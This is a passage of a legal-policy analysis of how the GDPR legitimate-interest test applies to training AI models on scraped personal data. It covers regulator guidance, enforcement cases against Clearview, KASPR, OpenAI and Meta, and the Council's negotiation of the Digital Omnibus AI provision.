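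This gap affects the Board's example of a text-generating system that would generally pass the balancing test. The CNIL's recommendation gives the same example in almost identical words. The developer in the example uses only freely accessible sources in which the data subjects themselves have clearly made the content public. It leaves out copyrighted works whose owners have objected, limits the model's tendency to memorise and repeat its training data, restricts problematic output, helps people to exercise their rights, and names its sources. A large developer could adopt many of these safeguards. The condition on sources is much harder to meet, because newspapers and forums contain a lot of information that people did not publish about themselves. The example therefore offers limited support to anyone training a frontier model on a large share of the web, although the Board does not say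 that such a developer would fail the test.

### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

The ban on processing sensitive data creates a separate difficulty. Under the Court's strict reading of it in *Meta*, almost any large web crawl would be unlawful unless an exception applied, because some pages are bound to mention a person's illness.

To limit the ban, the Board looks to *GC and Others*, a judgment that applied it to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine's duty arises from listing a page in the results for a person's name. It checks the page when that person asks, and does not have to check every page on the web in advance.

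The EDPB thinks that this reasoning can also apply to AI training, if the developer shows that:

- its processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant respects;
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally, in spite of measures to avoid them;
- it is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and to what extent, the data include sensitive items;
- it takes the measures within its power to prevent the spread of such data.

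Those measures continue throughout the model's life. The developer filters sources before collection and deletes sensitive items as soon as it finds them, including any that someone plausibly reports. During development, it tests whether outsiders can extract such data from the model. Once the model is in use, the operator constantly monitors its output and blocks any sensitive data.

The comparison with search engines is not entirely convincing, because a search engine can respond to a complaint by removing a link, but the Board acknowledges that a developer cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model. The nearest equivalent is filtering the model's output. The Board does not say which similarities are relevant, and warns only that the judgment is not a general exemption. The third condition is also, oddly, easiest to meet for a developer that crawls without any criteria, since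 it can most easily show that it could not know what it was collecting, although this counts against it at the necessity step.

Legislators may settle the matter first. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) notes that the pending amendments to the GDPR could create an explicit legal basis for processing residual sensitive data, subject to robust safeguards. It suggests that the Board's list of measures might then show what those safeguards should be.

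### Where national regulators differ

In a study published in *International Data Privacy Law* in March 2026, legal scholars Li, Zhang, Zheng and Li compared 19 sets of guidelines that authorities around the world had issued between 2020 and 2024. According to PPC Land's *GDPR's AI training legal battle* (2026), a press account, all 19 recognise legitimate interest as a relevant basis for AI training. The regulators agree most about people's right to opt out, partly about reasonable expectations, and least about data minimisation and whether web scraping is necessary.

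Britain's ICO changed its mind about how rigorously developers must justify necessity. At first it saw little need for rigorous justification, because it considered other ways of building AI impractical. In later guidance it told developers to justify their approach, especially if they scrape the web, which it regards as high-risk. According to the study, this change "could fundamentally reshape the development pathways for AI systems". That seems optimistic, since a developer who gives a good justification can continue scraping.

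The French regulator, the CNIL, gives more concrete help than most. Its separate sheet on scraping, *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), says that scraping is not prohibited as such and requires a case-by-case analysis, though the CNIL has also called for specific legislation. The study, which covers guidance up to 2024, describes the CNIL as saying that mass scraping for AI typically fails the test of reasonable expectations. The current text is milder and says people may know that others can reuse what they post, but cannot expect this in every situation or for every kind of data.

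The CNIL also gives an example of a developer that is unlikely to pass the balancing test. The developer collects images indiscriminately from numerous sites, does not exclude pornographic ones, takes no precautions against memorisation, and describes its purpose as "the provision of new services". Few competent developers would make all of these mistakes at once, so the example does not help much with less clear-cut cases. French guidance also does not bind other regulators. Skadden's *CNIL Clarifies GDPR Basis for AI Training* (2025) reports that the CNIL recognises that its position is not harmonised across the EU.

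### Can a developer comply at the scale of the web?

*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the legal blog Privacy World, praises the Board for admitting that a developer may not know what it has collected, that it is hard to make a model unlearn something, and that some of the necessary legal assessments belong partly to other authorities and courts. But the post objects that the Board does not always adjust its requirements to reflect these facts.

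The EDPB says that developers must meet the duty of accountability, which means being able to prove compliance, even when they cannot say exactly whose data they hold. It concedes that it is "not obvious how to meet" the duty in that case.

The Board is more lenient about other duties. A company must normally inform people when it obtains their data from another source, but the GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In one of the Board's examples, a developer collects twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers. It may publish a notice on its website instead of contacting everyone, if it also takes protective measures. In another, a developer adapts a model using two years of discussions among a closed group of 5,000 people. It has their full names and email addresses and must inform each of them. The Board also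 says that data minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, as long as the developer decides beforehand what data it needs.

This is a reasonable answer to a developer that crawls without criteria. The developer chose that method, so it would be strange if not knowing the results excused it from the duty to account for them. The answer is less satisfactory for a developer that filters its sources carefully but still cannot list the people in its dataset. The Board does not say when such a developer has done enough.

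Privacy advocates have the opposite worry. In its comments on the draft, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, urged the Board to "go further". EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, had already warned in *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025) that ambiguities in the 2024 Opinion may let companies evade the rules.

Both complaints can be right, because a regulator can set a demanding standard but leave it so vague that companies don't have to change much. According to PPC Land, Li and colleagues warn that legitimate interest could become "little more than a formality". Under most of the guidelines they studied, developers should process only the data they strictly need, but there are no benchmarks for how much that is.

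## Which step failed in the cases against AI and scraping companies?

Regulators and courts have applied the test to AI and scraping companies in only a few formal rulings, with very different results. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from scraped photographs, lost before the French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators, and the French regulator decided its case at the balancing step. KASPR, a French seller of contact details, lost because its use of LinkedIn users' data went beyond what they could expect. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court annulled the fine without ruling on the test. Meta won on all three steps in a preliminary case in Cologne.

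### Clearview AI in France

Clearview, an American company founded in 2017, runs a search engine for faces. It collects images containing faces from millions of public web pages, including social networks, news sites and employers' staff pages. It converts each face into a *biometric template*, a numerical code that distinguishes that face from others. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software returns pictures with similar templates and the addresses of the pages they came from.

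The CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* reports that the company had collected more than twenty billion images, including pictures of children. Clearview excluded only a few hundred web addresses, all linked to popular adult sites.

Clearview has no office in the EU, but the GDPR applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, and the CNIL found that Clearview's did. A Clearview search shows where a person appears online and in what context, and repeating the search later shows what has changed.

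The case began with people who could not get Clearview to show them their data or erase it. In November 2021 the CNIL ordered the company to comply within two months. Clearview did not respond to the order or to two reminders, and it sent nobody to the hearing in October 2022.

Since Clearview had never named a legal basis, the CNIL looked for one itself. The company had not obtained consent, and the bases for contracts, legal obligations, vital interests and public tasks did not fit, which left only legitimate interest. The CNIL assumed for the sake of argument that the money Clearview makes from its database could count as an interest, then went straight to the balancing test without examining whether a smaller database would have served as well.

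At the balancing step, the CNIL found that Clearview's intrusion was severe. Clearview gathers many pictures of the same person, links them to pages that may reveal the person's tastes, politics or religion, and holds a template that can identify the person in a new photograph. The CNIL thought this probably affected several million people in France. They could not reasonably have expected it, because someone who posts a photograph may expect strangers to look at it from time to time, but not to use it for facial recognition software. Most people also did not know that Clearview's software existed.

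The CNIL said much less about the benefits. It treated the processing as purely commercial, regardless of how the police used it, and so gave no weight to the crimes a face search might solve. Clearview says its service has helped identify many child victims of exploitation, a claim that PwC Legal's *The Dutch Data Protection Authority strikes again* (2024) repeats. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) mentions a German case in which journalists using a similar tool helped end a decades-long search for a terrorist.

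Benefits to third parties can count, as the lenders' needs did in *SCHUFA*. The Court of Justice objected that Meta's crime-prevention argument had nothing to do with the company's business, but that objection hardly applies to Clearview, which sells to the police. Clearview might well have lost even if it had argued the point. But because it did not, the decision is a poor guide to how much a public benefit weighs against a serious intrusion.

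The CNIL fined Clearview €20 million, the most the GDPR allows for breaches of this kind unless a company's turnover is large enough to raise the limit. Clearview had not disclosed its turnover. The CNIL also ordered it to stop processing the data of people in France without a legal basis, and gave it two months to comply before a penalty of €100,000 per day applied. According to the compliance service DataGuidance, Clearview did not comply, and the CNIL imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million.

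### The other Clearview decisions

Eight months earlier, Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, had fined Clearview €20 million in its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022). It also banned further collection and processing of data about people in Italy and ordered the company to erase what it had. *Facial recognition*, the EDPB's summary of the decision, states that Clearview's legitimate interest does not qualify as a legal basis, but does not say which step of the test the company failed.

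The Greek regulator also fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, after the digital rights group Homo Digitalis complained on behalf of someone who had asked the company for their data. Clearview argued that it offers only a preview of images and does not systematically monitor anyone. According to the consultancy dsn group, the regulator found that no legal basis in Article 6 applied, and neither did any exception to the ban on processing sensitive data.

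This second finding would have been enough to decide the case. Biometric data used to identify someone count as sensitive, so a legitimate interest cannot justify processing them. The Dutch regulator made the same finding in May 2024, and PwC Legal reasonably asks why it applied the legitimate-interest test at all. The results in the Clearview cases therefore did not depend on the balancing, though it does show how regulators reason.

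Of the four decisions, only the Dutch one clearly treats the purpose step as an obstacle. According to the Library of Congress, the regulator held that Clearview's business interests do not qualify as legitimate. The main reason, as PwC Legal summarises it, was that Clearview's operations, and with them its freedom to conduct a business, consisted entirely of infringing people's privacy. The regulator also gave two reasons that belong to the balancing step. Clearview could follow a person for their whole life without restriction, and people with no relationship to the company cannot expect it to process their data.

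The reasoning at the purpose step is doubtful. The whole test is meant to determine whether Clearview unlawfully infringes privacy, so a regulator that assumes the answer at the start makes the later steps unnecessary. The Dutch regulator also still held the strict view of commercial interests that the Court of Justice rejected five months later in the tennis case. *European Court overrules Dutch Data Protection Authority*, by the law firm CMS, describes that ruling as much-needed clarity. The points about scale and expectations do not depend on the strict view and would probably support the same result.

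A new company that planned to build a face-recognition database through untargeted scraping of facial images would now fail at the purpose step. The EU's AI Act has since banned the practice, so the company would have no lawful interest to weigh against the interests of the people pictured.

The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million, which brought the four original fines to €90.5 million. The regulator also issued four orders to end the violations, backed by penalties of up to €5.1 million. When the Dutch fine became public in September 2024, the Dutch trade magazine Computable (2024) reported that Clearview had not paid the French and Greek fines. Clearview could no longer appeal against the Dutch decision because it had not objected to it. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable", in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's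 *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024).

### The British dispute over jurisdiction

In Britain, the dispute between Clearview and the ICO has so far been about whether the law applies to the company at all. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which ruled in October 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The tribunal thought Clearview's processing fell outside the scope of the GDPR because the company served foreign police and security agencies.

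On appeal in October 2025, the Upper Tribunal disagreed. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) held that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control. A private company does not fall within it merely because its customers perform state functions. The tribunal also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly, to include machines collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later profiling, even if another organisation does the profiling and no human watches.

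This broad reading could matter to foreign AI developers that scrape the web, but the judges were considering a tool that customers use to look up individuals. A chatbot's training data is not usually used for that purpose.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the notice were justified. Before the First-tier Tribunal could do so, the Upper Tribunal let Clearview appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction, according to a 19 December 2025 update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The law firm Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) still treated the appeal as pending in March 2026, so almost four years after the fine, no British tribunal had decided whether it was justified.

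### KASPR and the privacy settings on LinkedIn

KASPR sells a browser extension that gives salespeople and recruiters the professional contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visit. Its database held about 160 million contacts. LinkedIn lets users decide who can see their contact details, but KASPR collected even details that users had made visible only to their own network. In December 2024 the CNIL fined KASPR €240,000.

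The CNIL found that KASPR had no legal basis for collecting the details of people who had limited them to their connections, because these people would not reasonably expect a company to collect their details and sell them to strangers. It ordered KASPR to stop collecting such details and to delete those it already had. If KASPR could not tell who had limited their details, it had to inform everyone concerned and let them object.

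KASPR's defeat was much narrower than Clearview's. The CNIL let the company continue its business with details that users had left visible to everyone. Unlike a robots.txt file, a privacy setting records the choice of the person concerned, but a developer that collects text from the open web will often find no such setting.

### OpenAI's fine in Italy

On 2 November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, which it had briefly banned in 2023, and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) quotes the finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", which sounds as if the Garante had weighed the training and found it unjustified.

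According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante found that OpenAI had not proved that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began to process personal data. This was a failure of accountability, which comes before any of the three steps of the legitimate-interest test. A bookseller makes the same mistake by installing a justifiable camera without first working out why it is lawful.

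This kind of violation is useful for anyone who wants to use the test as a template, because a regulator can establish it by asking for a dated document, without comparing benefits with harms. But a company can easily avoid the charge by writing the document and then training the same model.

The legal basis was only one of five charges. The others were that OpenAI had not reported a March 2023 data breach to the Garante, had an inadequate privacy policy, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out an information campaign it had been ordered to run. OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision.

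### The one-stop-shop rule

The annulment depended on which regulator had the power to decide. When a company's processing affects people in several member states, the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule puts one regulator, the *lead authority*, in charge. This is the regulator of the country where the company has its main or only establishment in the EU. It works with the other regulators concerned, but it adopts the decision. The rule is meant to spare companies conflicting orders from different countries and to keep the law uniform.

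A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national regulator may act on its own territory. This is why four of them could fine Clearview for much the same conduct.

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but it gained one during the Italian investigation. The Garante formally opened its sanction proceedings on 26 January 2024, and on 15 February Ireland's regulator confirmed OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Garante issued its fine nearly nine months later.

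The Garante argued that the rule should not apply retroactively to violations that OpenAI had completed before February 2024. It had sent Ireland the material on violations it considered ongoing and kept the rest. The argument seems fair, because every national regulator had power over OpenAI when the conduct took place.

The Rome court rejected it, relying largely on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company creates its main or only EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already adopted a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion deals, in the opinion's own words, "mainly" with continuing violations. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only".

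The court also had practical reasons. If jurisdiction depended on whether a violation was complete, a judge would have to examine the merits just to decide who had jurisdiction. A single investigation could also be split between countries, as this one had been. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

Regulators other than the lead authority can still act on matters that affect only their own country, adopt provisional measures in an emergency, or take over if the lead authority declines a case. The court found that none of these exceptions applied.

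The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains that the court accepted OpenAI's first ground and so did not decide the other nine. One of those challenged the finding about the legal basis. PPC Land's report on the judgment likewise says that it rests almost entirely on a single procedural point. The ruling therefore does not support the view that OpenAI's training was lawful or the view that it was unlawful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, said that the court had overturned the substance of the regulator's decision, but the court's published reasons show otherwise. The commentary also called the Italian fine the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over generative AI. By that count, none remained after the ruling.

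Italian law allows an appeal in such cases only to the Court of Cassation, and only on points of law. It is unclear whether the Garante has brought one.

### Meta in Cologne

The most favourable ruling for an AI developer came from a civil court. In April 2025 Meta announced that on 27 May, about a year later than first planned, it would start training its AI on what adult users in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Users could object. On 12 May the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The association could sue in Germany, even though Ireland's regulator supervises Meta, because the one-stop-shop rule binds regulators, not civil courts.

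The court refused the injunction on 23 May, eleven days after the application. Taylor Wessing (2025), written after the full reasons became available, considers them an important reference point for any company that wants to train AI on user or customer data.

BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that the association argued at the purpose step that Meta had not demonstrated a legitimate interest. The court disagreed and accepted training an AI system as a legitimate aim, which is not surprising after *KNLTB*.

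At the necessity step, the court found that training requires large amounts of data, that Meta could not reliably and completely anonymise the data, and that no milder means would be equally effective. The last finding matters most because if the court had asked only whether an alternative would perform adequately, which was the Advocate General's standard in *Huber*, it would have had to consider how good Meta's model needed to be.

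At the balancing step, the court considered that Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could find anyway. Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and informed users, who could keep their posts out of the training by objecting or making them private. Meta would also remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that finds the ruling convincing, notes that Meta developed the right to object and the de-identification measures while working with Ireland's regulator and other EU authorities. The judges accepted that the posts might contain information about children and other third parties, but did not think this changed the result.

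This reasoning is weakest for old posts. An announcement in 2024 may shape what people expect when they post afterwards, but under the approach in *KNLTB* it should count for little with posts from 2012. An opt-out helps owners of old posts if they still use their accounts and see the notice. It helps less if they have stopped logging in, and someone who appears in a friend's post may not know there is anything to object to.

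Public posts are also bound to contain sensitive data, which the GDPR generally bans companies from processing. The Cologne judges, drawing on *GC and Others*, held that for third parties' data the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. Critics can point to the Court of Justice's stricter reading of the ban in *Meta*. The EDPB's 2026 draft on scraping moves closer to the Cologne view, but it does not let developers wait for a request before acting.

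The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, which restricts combining personal data from different services. This argument failed too, as the lawyers Wojtas and Mecklenburg report in *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA*.

Hamburg's data protection regulator disagreed with the court. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), writing just before the judgment, it had opened urgent proceedings against Meta and intended to forbid training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months. It dropped the proceedings after the judgment. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because the matter was not urgent, without examining the three steps.

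The Cologne judgment is final, but only within urgent proceedings, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) points out. The judges made a summary assessment and could not wait for an answer from the Court of Justice, and other courts are free to disagree. Still, only in this case did a court apply all three steps to the training of a generative model, and it found that the training passed.

### Did anyone weigh what the system could do?

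In the Clearview cases, the French and Dutch regulators objected to the collection of pictures largely because the finished tool lets a customer identify a stranger from a photograph and find out about their life. The same pictures in an ordinary image archive would have been a much smaller intrusion. The regulators did not wait for proof that a customer had misused the tool.

Clearview's tool can identify only the people whose photographs it holds, so the people it endangers are also its data subjects. A general-purpose model can also harm people whose data it was not trained on. The Cologne judges considered what Meta would do with people's posts, but the resulting model's ability to help with fraud or a cyberattack did not affect the result. They also accepted Meta's interest in training the model without asking how capable it would be. The Italian charge about OpenAI's legal basis would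 have been the same for a model of any ability.

| Case | Purpose | Necessity | Balancing | Capability of the system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview, France (2022) | Assumed | Not examined | Failed | Counted as part of the intrusion | €20 million and an order; €5.2 million more for ignoring it |
| Clearview, Italy and Greece (2022) | No legal basis; official summaries name no step | As left | As left | Not mentioned in the summaries | €20 million each; the Greek fine unpaid in September 2024 |
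| Clearview, Netherlands (2024) | Failed, on doubtful grounds | Not decisive | Failed | Counted as part of the intrusion | €30.5 million and four orders; Clearview calls them unenforceable |
| Clearview, UK (2022–) | Not reached by the tribunals | Not reached | Not reached | Considered only for jurisdiction | £7.5 million fine under appeal |
| KASPR, France (2024) | Not decisive | Not decisive | Failed for people who had restricted their details | Not an issue | €240,000 and an order |
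| OpenAI, Italy (2024–2026) | Not reached; no legal basis identified in time | Not reached | Not reached | Not an issue | €15 million fine, annulled for lack of jurisdiction |
| Meta, Cologne (2025) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Not weighed | Injunction refused |

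## Has the test restrained AI companies so far?

European regulators have used data protection law to delay the training of AI models and to change which data go into them. But no company is known to have abandoned a training run because the run failed the legitimate-interest test. The delays and changes came mostly from negotiation, bans and one urgent court application, and hardly at all from fines.

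### One final decision, later annulled

In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum counted the GDPR decisions about the period when companies first offered generative AI to the public. It found only one in all of Europe, the OpenAI fine, which the Rome court had just annulled.

Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. The Polish case began with a security researcher's complaint that ChatGPT had invented biographical details. The EDPB set up a task force to coordinate the investigations, but its May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views". Soon after the Italian fine, an official from another country's regulator said on a call that its decision on OpenAI was ready and about to appear, but it had not appeared by March 2026.

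The Forum thinks the one-stop-shop rule may have absorbed or frozen several national investigations once OpenAI had an Irish establishment. It also wonders whether regulators have become afraid of hindering innovation, but offers no direct evidence.

This narrow count leaves out Clearview and KASPR, which did not offer generative AI. It also leaves out a €5 million fine that Italy's Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, partly for failing to identify a legal basis in time. That decision concerned the chatbot service, and the Garante left the training of the underlying model to a separate inquiry.

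The count also ends in March. Since then the Board has published its draft guidelines on scraping and its final guidelines on legitimate interest, and Ireland's regulator has issued its statement on AI agents. None of these is a ruling in a case against a company, so they do not change the total.

In the same week as the OpenAI ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine that the country's regulator had imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before setting the fine. The regulator may now reassess the case, five years after its first decision. An AI developer that waited for a final judgment before changing its methods could train several generations of models in that time.

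### What companies changed without a ruling

The Cross-Border Data Forum describes several interventions by regulators that changed what companies did, although none ended in a lasting fine.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had the quickest results. Within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training, and an age check. The Forum also thinks the wider investigations helped push OpenAI and other large AI companies to establish themselves in Europe and appoint data protection officers. But the model behind ChatGPT was already trained, and none of these steps removed anyone's data from it, because the opt-out could only affect later training.

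Meta had to change its plans before training began. In June 2024, after talks with Ireland's regulator, it agreed to pause its plan to train language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. During the pause, the regulator asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models, and Meta revised the plan to include clearer notices, better ways for users to object, de-identification of the data, and filters on the model's output. Meta began training in May 2025, after the Cologne court refused to stop it.

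The new conditions kept the central idea of Meta's original proposal. Meta still used adults' public posts without asking for consent, and people who did not want this still had to object. The Forum's claim that the conditions "bore little resemblance" to the proposal therefore seems too strong. The pause also applied to only one source of data, so Meta could keep training models on its other data.

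Still, this is the best evidence that the test can affect a training run. Meta added safeguards of a kind that the Board counts as mitigating measures at the balancing step, and the Cologne judges later relied on several of them. Meta had a reason to offer them before anyone ruled on the balance, because each one improved its chances of passing.

Ireland's regulator was more forceful with X. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop the company using European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before. X agreed to stop the processing permanently, and the case ended in September without a judgment on any of the test's three steps.

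Under its undertaking, X permanently gave up only the European posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and xAI went on developing Grok. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok, which suggests that the undertaking had not settled the matter.

Italy has also banned the Chinese AI service DeepSeek, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. The Forum attributes the ban to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. The company lost access to the Italian market but did not have to change its model. Nobody weighed DeepSeek's interests against those of the people in its training data, because the company had not taken part in the process that would have led to this.

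Meta postponed and altered its training, X excluded some data, OpenAI changed its service and its future use of data, and DeepSeek lost a market. No regulator in these cases objected to how capable the model would be. A developer with other text to replace the disputed posts could have complied in full and still produced an equally capable model.

Timing seems to have mattered more than the size of any penalty. Ireland's regulator could influence Meta's training because it knew about the plan in advance, and it knew partly because Meta had to tell its own users. A developer that scrapes the web usually has no direct relationship with the people whose data it collects, and under the Board's draft guidelines it may sometimes only have to post a notice on its website. Regulators might not hear of its training run until the model is on sale.

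The Forum points out that negotiation can improve a particular company's practices but does not create a precedent that clarifies for other companies what the law requires. After the case against X, for example, other social networks had no judgment to consult on whether they may train on their users' posts.

### Companies that assess themselves

Most companies that rely on legitimate interest carry out the three steps themselves and never negotiate with a regulator. The EDPB warns that a proper assessment "is not a straightforward exercise", but the GDPR does not generally require a company to publish its written assessment or have anyone else approve it. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell how seriously a company took the assessment.

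Vague interests were a common fault in the cases in McIntyre's digest for the Board, so some companies failed at the easiest part of the test, which is to name the interest. Regulators had chosen to pursue these cases or had received complaints about them, so the digest does not show how often an ordinary assessment is defective.

Online advertising provides broader evidence because advertising companies declare their legal bases in a shared public register. *Purposes in IAB Europe's TCF* (Matte, Santos and Bielova, 2020) examines the industry framework behind that register. The framework lets companies choose between consent and legitimate interest for many of its purposes, but the paper argues that a large share of these purposes legally require consent. After reviewing the declarations of all advertisers registered in two versions of the framework, it concludes that hundreds had no legal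 basis that could count as compliant.

That number depends on the researchers' reading of the law, and the study is six years old. Still, it suggests that many companies will pick the more convenient legal basis if they only have to declare it.

The EDPB notes that private organisations often rely on legitimate interest when they scrape data for generative AI. Their assessments could be better than the advertisers' declarations, since the Board now gives them much more detailed instructions. There are also far fewer frontier developers than advertising companies, so a regulator could realistically read every developer's assessment, which it could never do for every website with an advertising banner. But the GDPR gives the regulator no general duty to ask for these assessments.

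### The Commission's Article 88c

While regulators were still working out how the test applies to AI, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to settle part of the question. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. On 20 November 2025, the Commission sent it to the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). The Commission maintained that the package would not weaken existing protections.

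Under the new Article 88c, a company could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data in developing and operating AI where this was "necessary for the interests of the controller" (quoted in *AI Act amendments*, a page by the web analytics company SealMetrics). The Commission's text repeated the exception for cases where the data subject's interests override the company's, and it required safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

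This version therefore kept the necessity and balancing steps. It mainly confirmed that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, which the Board had already accepted in 2024.

Opinions differed on whether that was worth doing. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the provision among the package's gains because it removes "significant legal uncertainty" that has hindered AI development in Europe. The industry group EAIF (2026) also supported it. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives a practical reason for it: companies often find it hard to rely on legitimate interest for AI, even though regulators accept the interest itself.

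But a law that settles the first step will not help companies much if they struggle mainly with the later ones. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the article "clarifies, but it does not transform", and adds that a right to object becomes largely theoretical once the data are in a trained model.

The lawyer Lokke Moerel similarly argues in IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* that the proposal "seems unnecessary" for companies that train on their own users' data, because it matches the practice that is already developing. Moerel also criticises the proposal for extending the opt-out to data scraped from the internet.

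The EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS, agreed in a joint opinion in February 2026 that the article adding legitimate interest as a basis for training AI was unnecessary, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If lawmakers kept the article, the regulators wanted it to be clear about the company's assessment and the right to object, and to require more transparency.

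### How the Council changed its mind

The Council moved away from the proposal during the first half of 2026. A first compromise text in February removed several of the Commission's wider changes, including the new definition of personal data. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed these deletions. The AI article was still under discussion, and Latvia objected to it in comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). Latvia argued that the GDPR is technologically neutral, meaning the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses, and that special provisions for AI would undermine this.

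Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the governments had turned explicitly against the article in their second compromise text, dated 15 April. But a text of 21 May, seen by the news service MLex, contained new language suggesting that AI development may rely on legitimate interest.

The May language was probably in an explanatory recital, not a binding article. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the compromise removed the legal basis for AI and that what remained of the Commission's reforms had largely moved into recitals and future EDPB guidance. It also predicted that new wording would achieve little unless lawmakers also reformed enforcement. Business groups were unhappy with the Council's retreat. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish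 employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, called it a step in entirely the wrong direction.

Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July. The AI provision, now numbered 88bis, returned in a text of 3 September, according to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026). ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's education trade unions, urged governments to reject the provision because of its possible effects on students' and teachers' data.

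Governments still disagreed in October. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to go on justifying any use of real data, and that Bulgaria and Estonia shared Latvia's objection. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted further changes to the GDPR. Germany pressed hardest. In late September it blocked a vote and proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether. The last compromise included a reference to a right to object to AI training, which some governments had campaigned for.

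The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's complaints included the lack of an impact assessment and the new rules on cookie banners, and its vote was hardly a protest against AI training.

### Does the balancing step survive?

The Council modestly describes the AI provision as "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal data", as quoted by White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council's critics read the same provision as the end of the balancing step.

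According to the German site KIberblick, Article 88bis allows companies to process personal data when developing and operating an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). KIberblick concludes that the balancing test still applies, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), to which Article 88bis refers. Rudl also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis.

noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation led by Max Schrems, disagrees. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the Council's text automatically assumes that a company has an overriding legitimate interest if it trains or uses any AI product. noyb warns that this would cover people who were never the company's customers, as well as chats and posts from decades ago. Schrems called it a "digital expropriation of Europeans".

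If KIberblick has reported the wording accurately, the rule lets companies rely on Article 6(1)(f) but does not declare that article's conditions met. A company would still have to show that it needs the data, and a regulator could still find in the balancing step that people's rights outweigh the company's interest.

noyb's fear is not baseless, however. Judges usually try to give a new law some effect. If Article 88bis only repeats what the Board already accepts, a company's lawyers will argue that lawmakers must have intended more, namely that AI training should normally win the balance. The prohibition on fixing the result in advance, which the Court of Justice established in *ASNEF*, would be of limited help here, because it binds national legislatures. The EU legislature can amend the test itself, as long as it respects the Charter.

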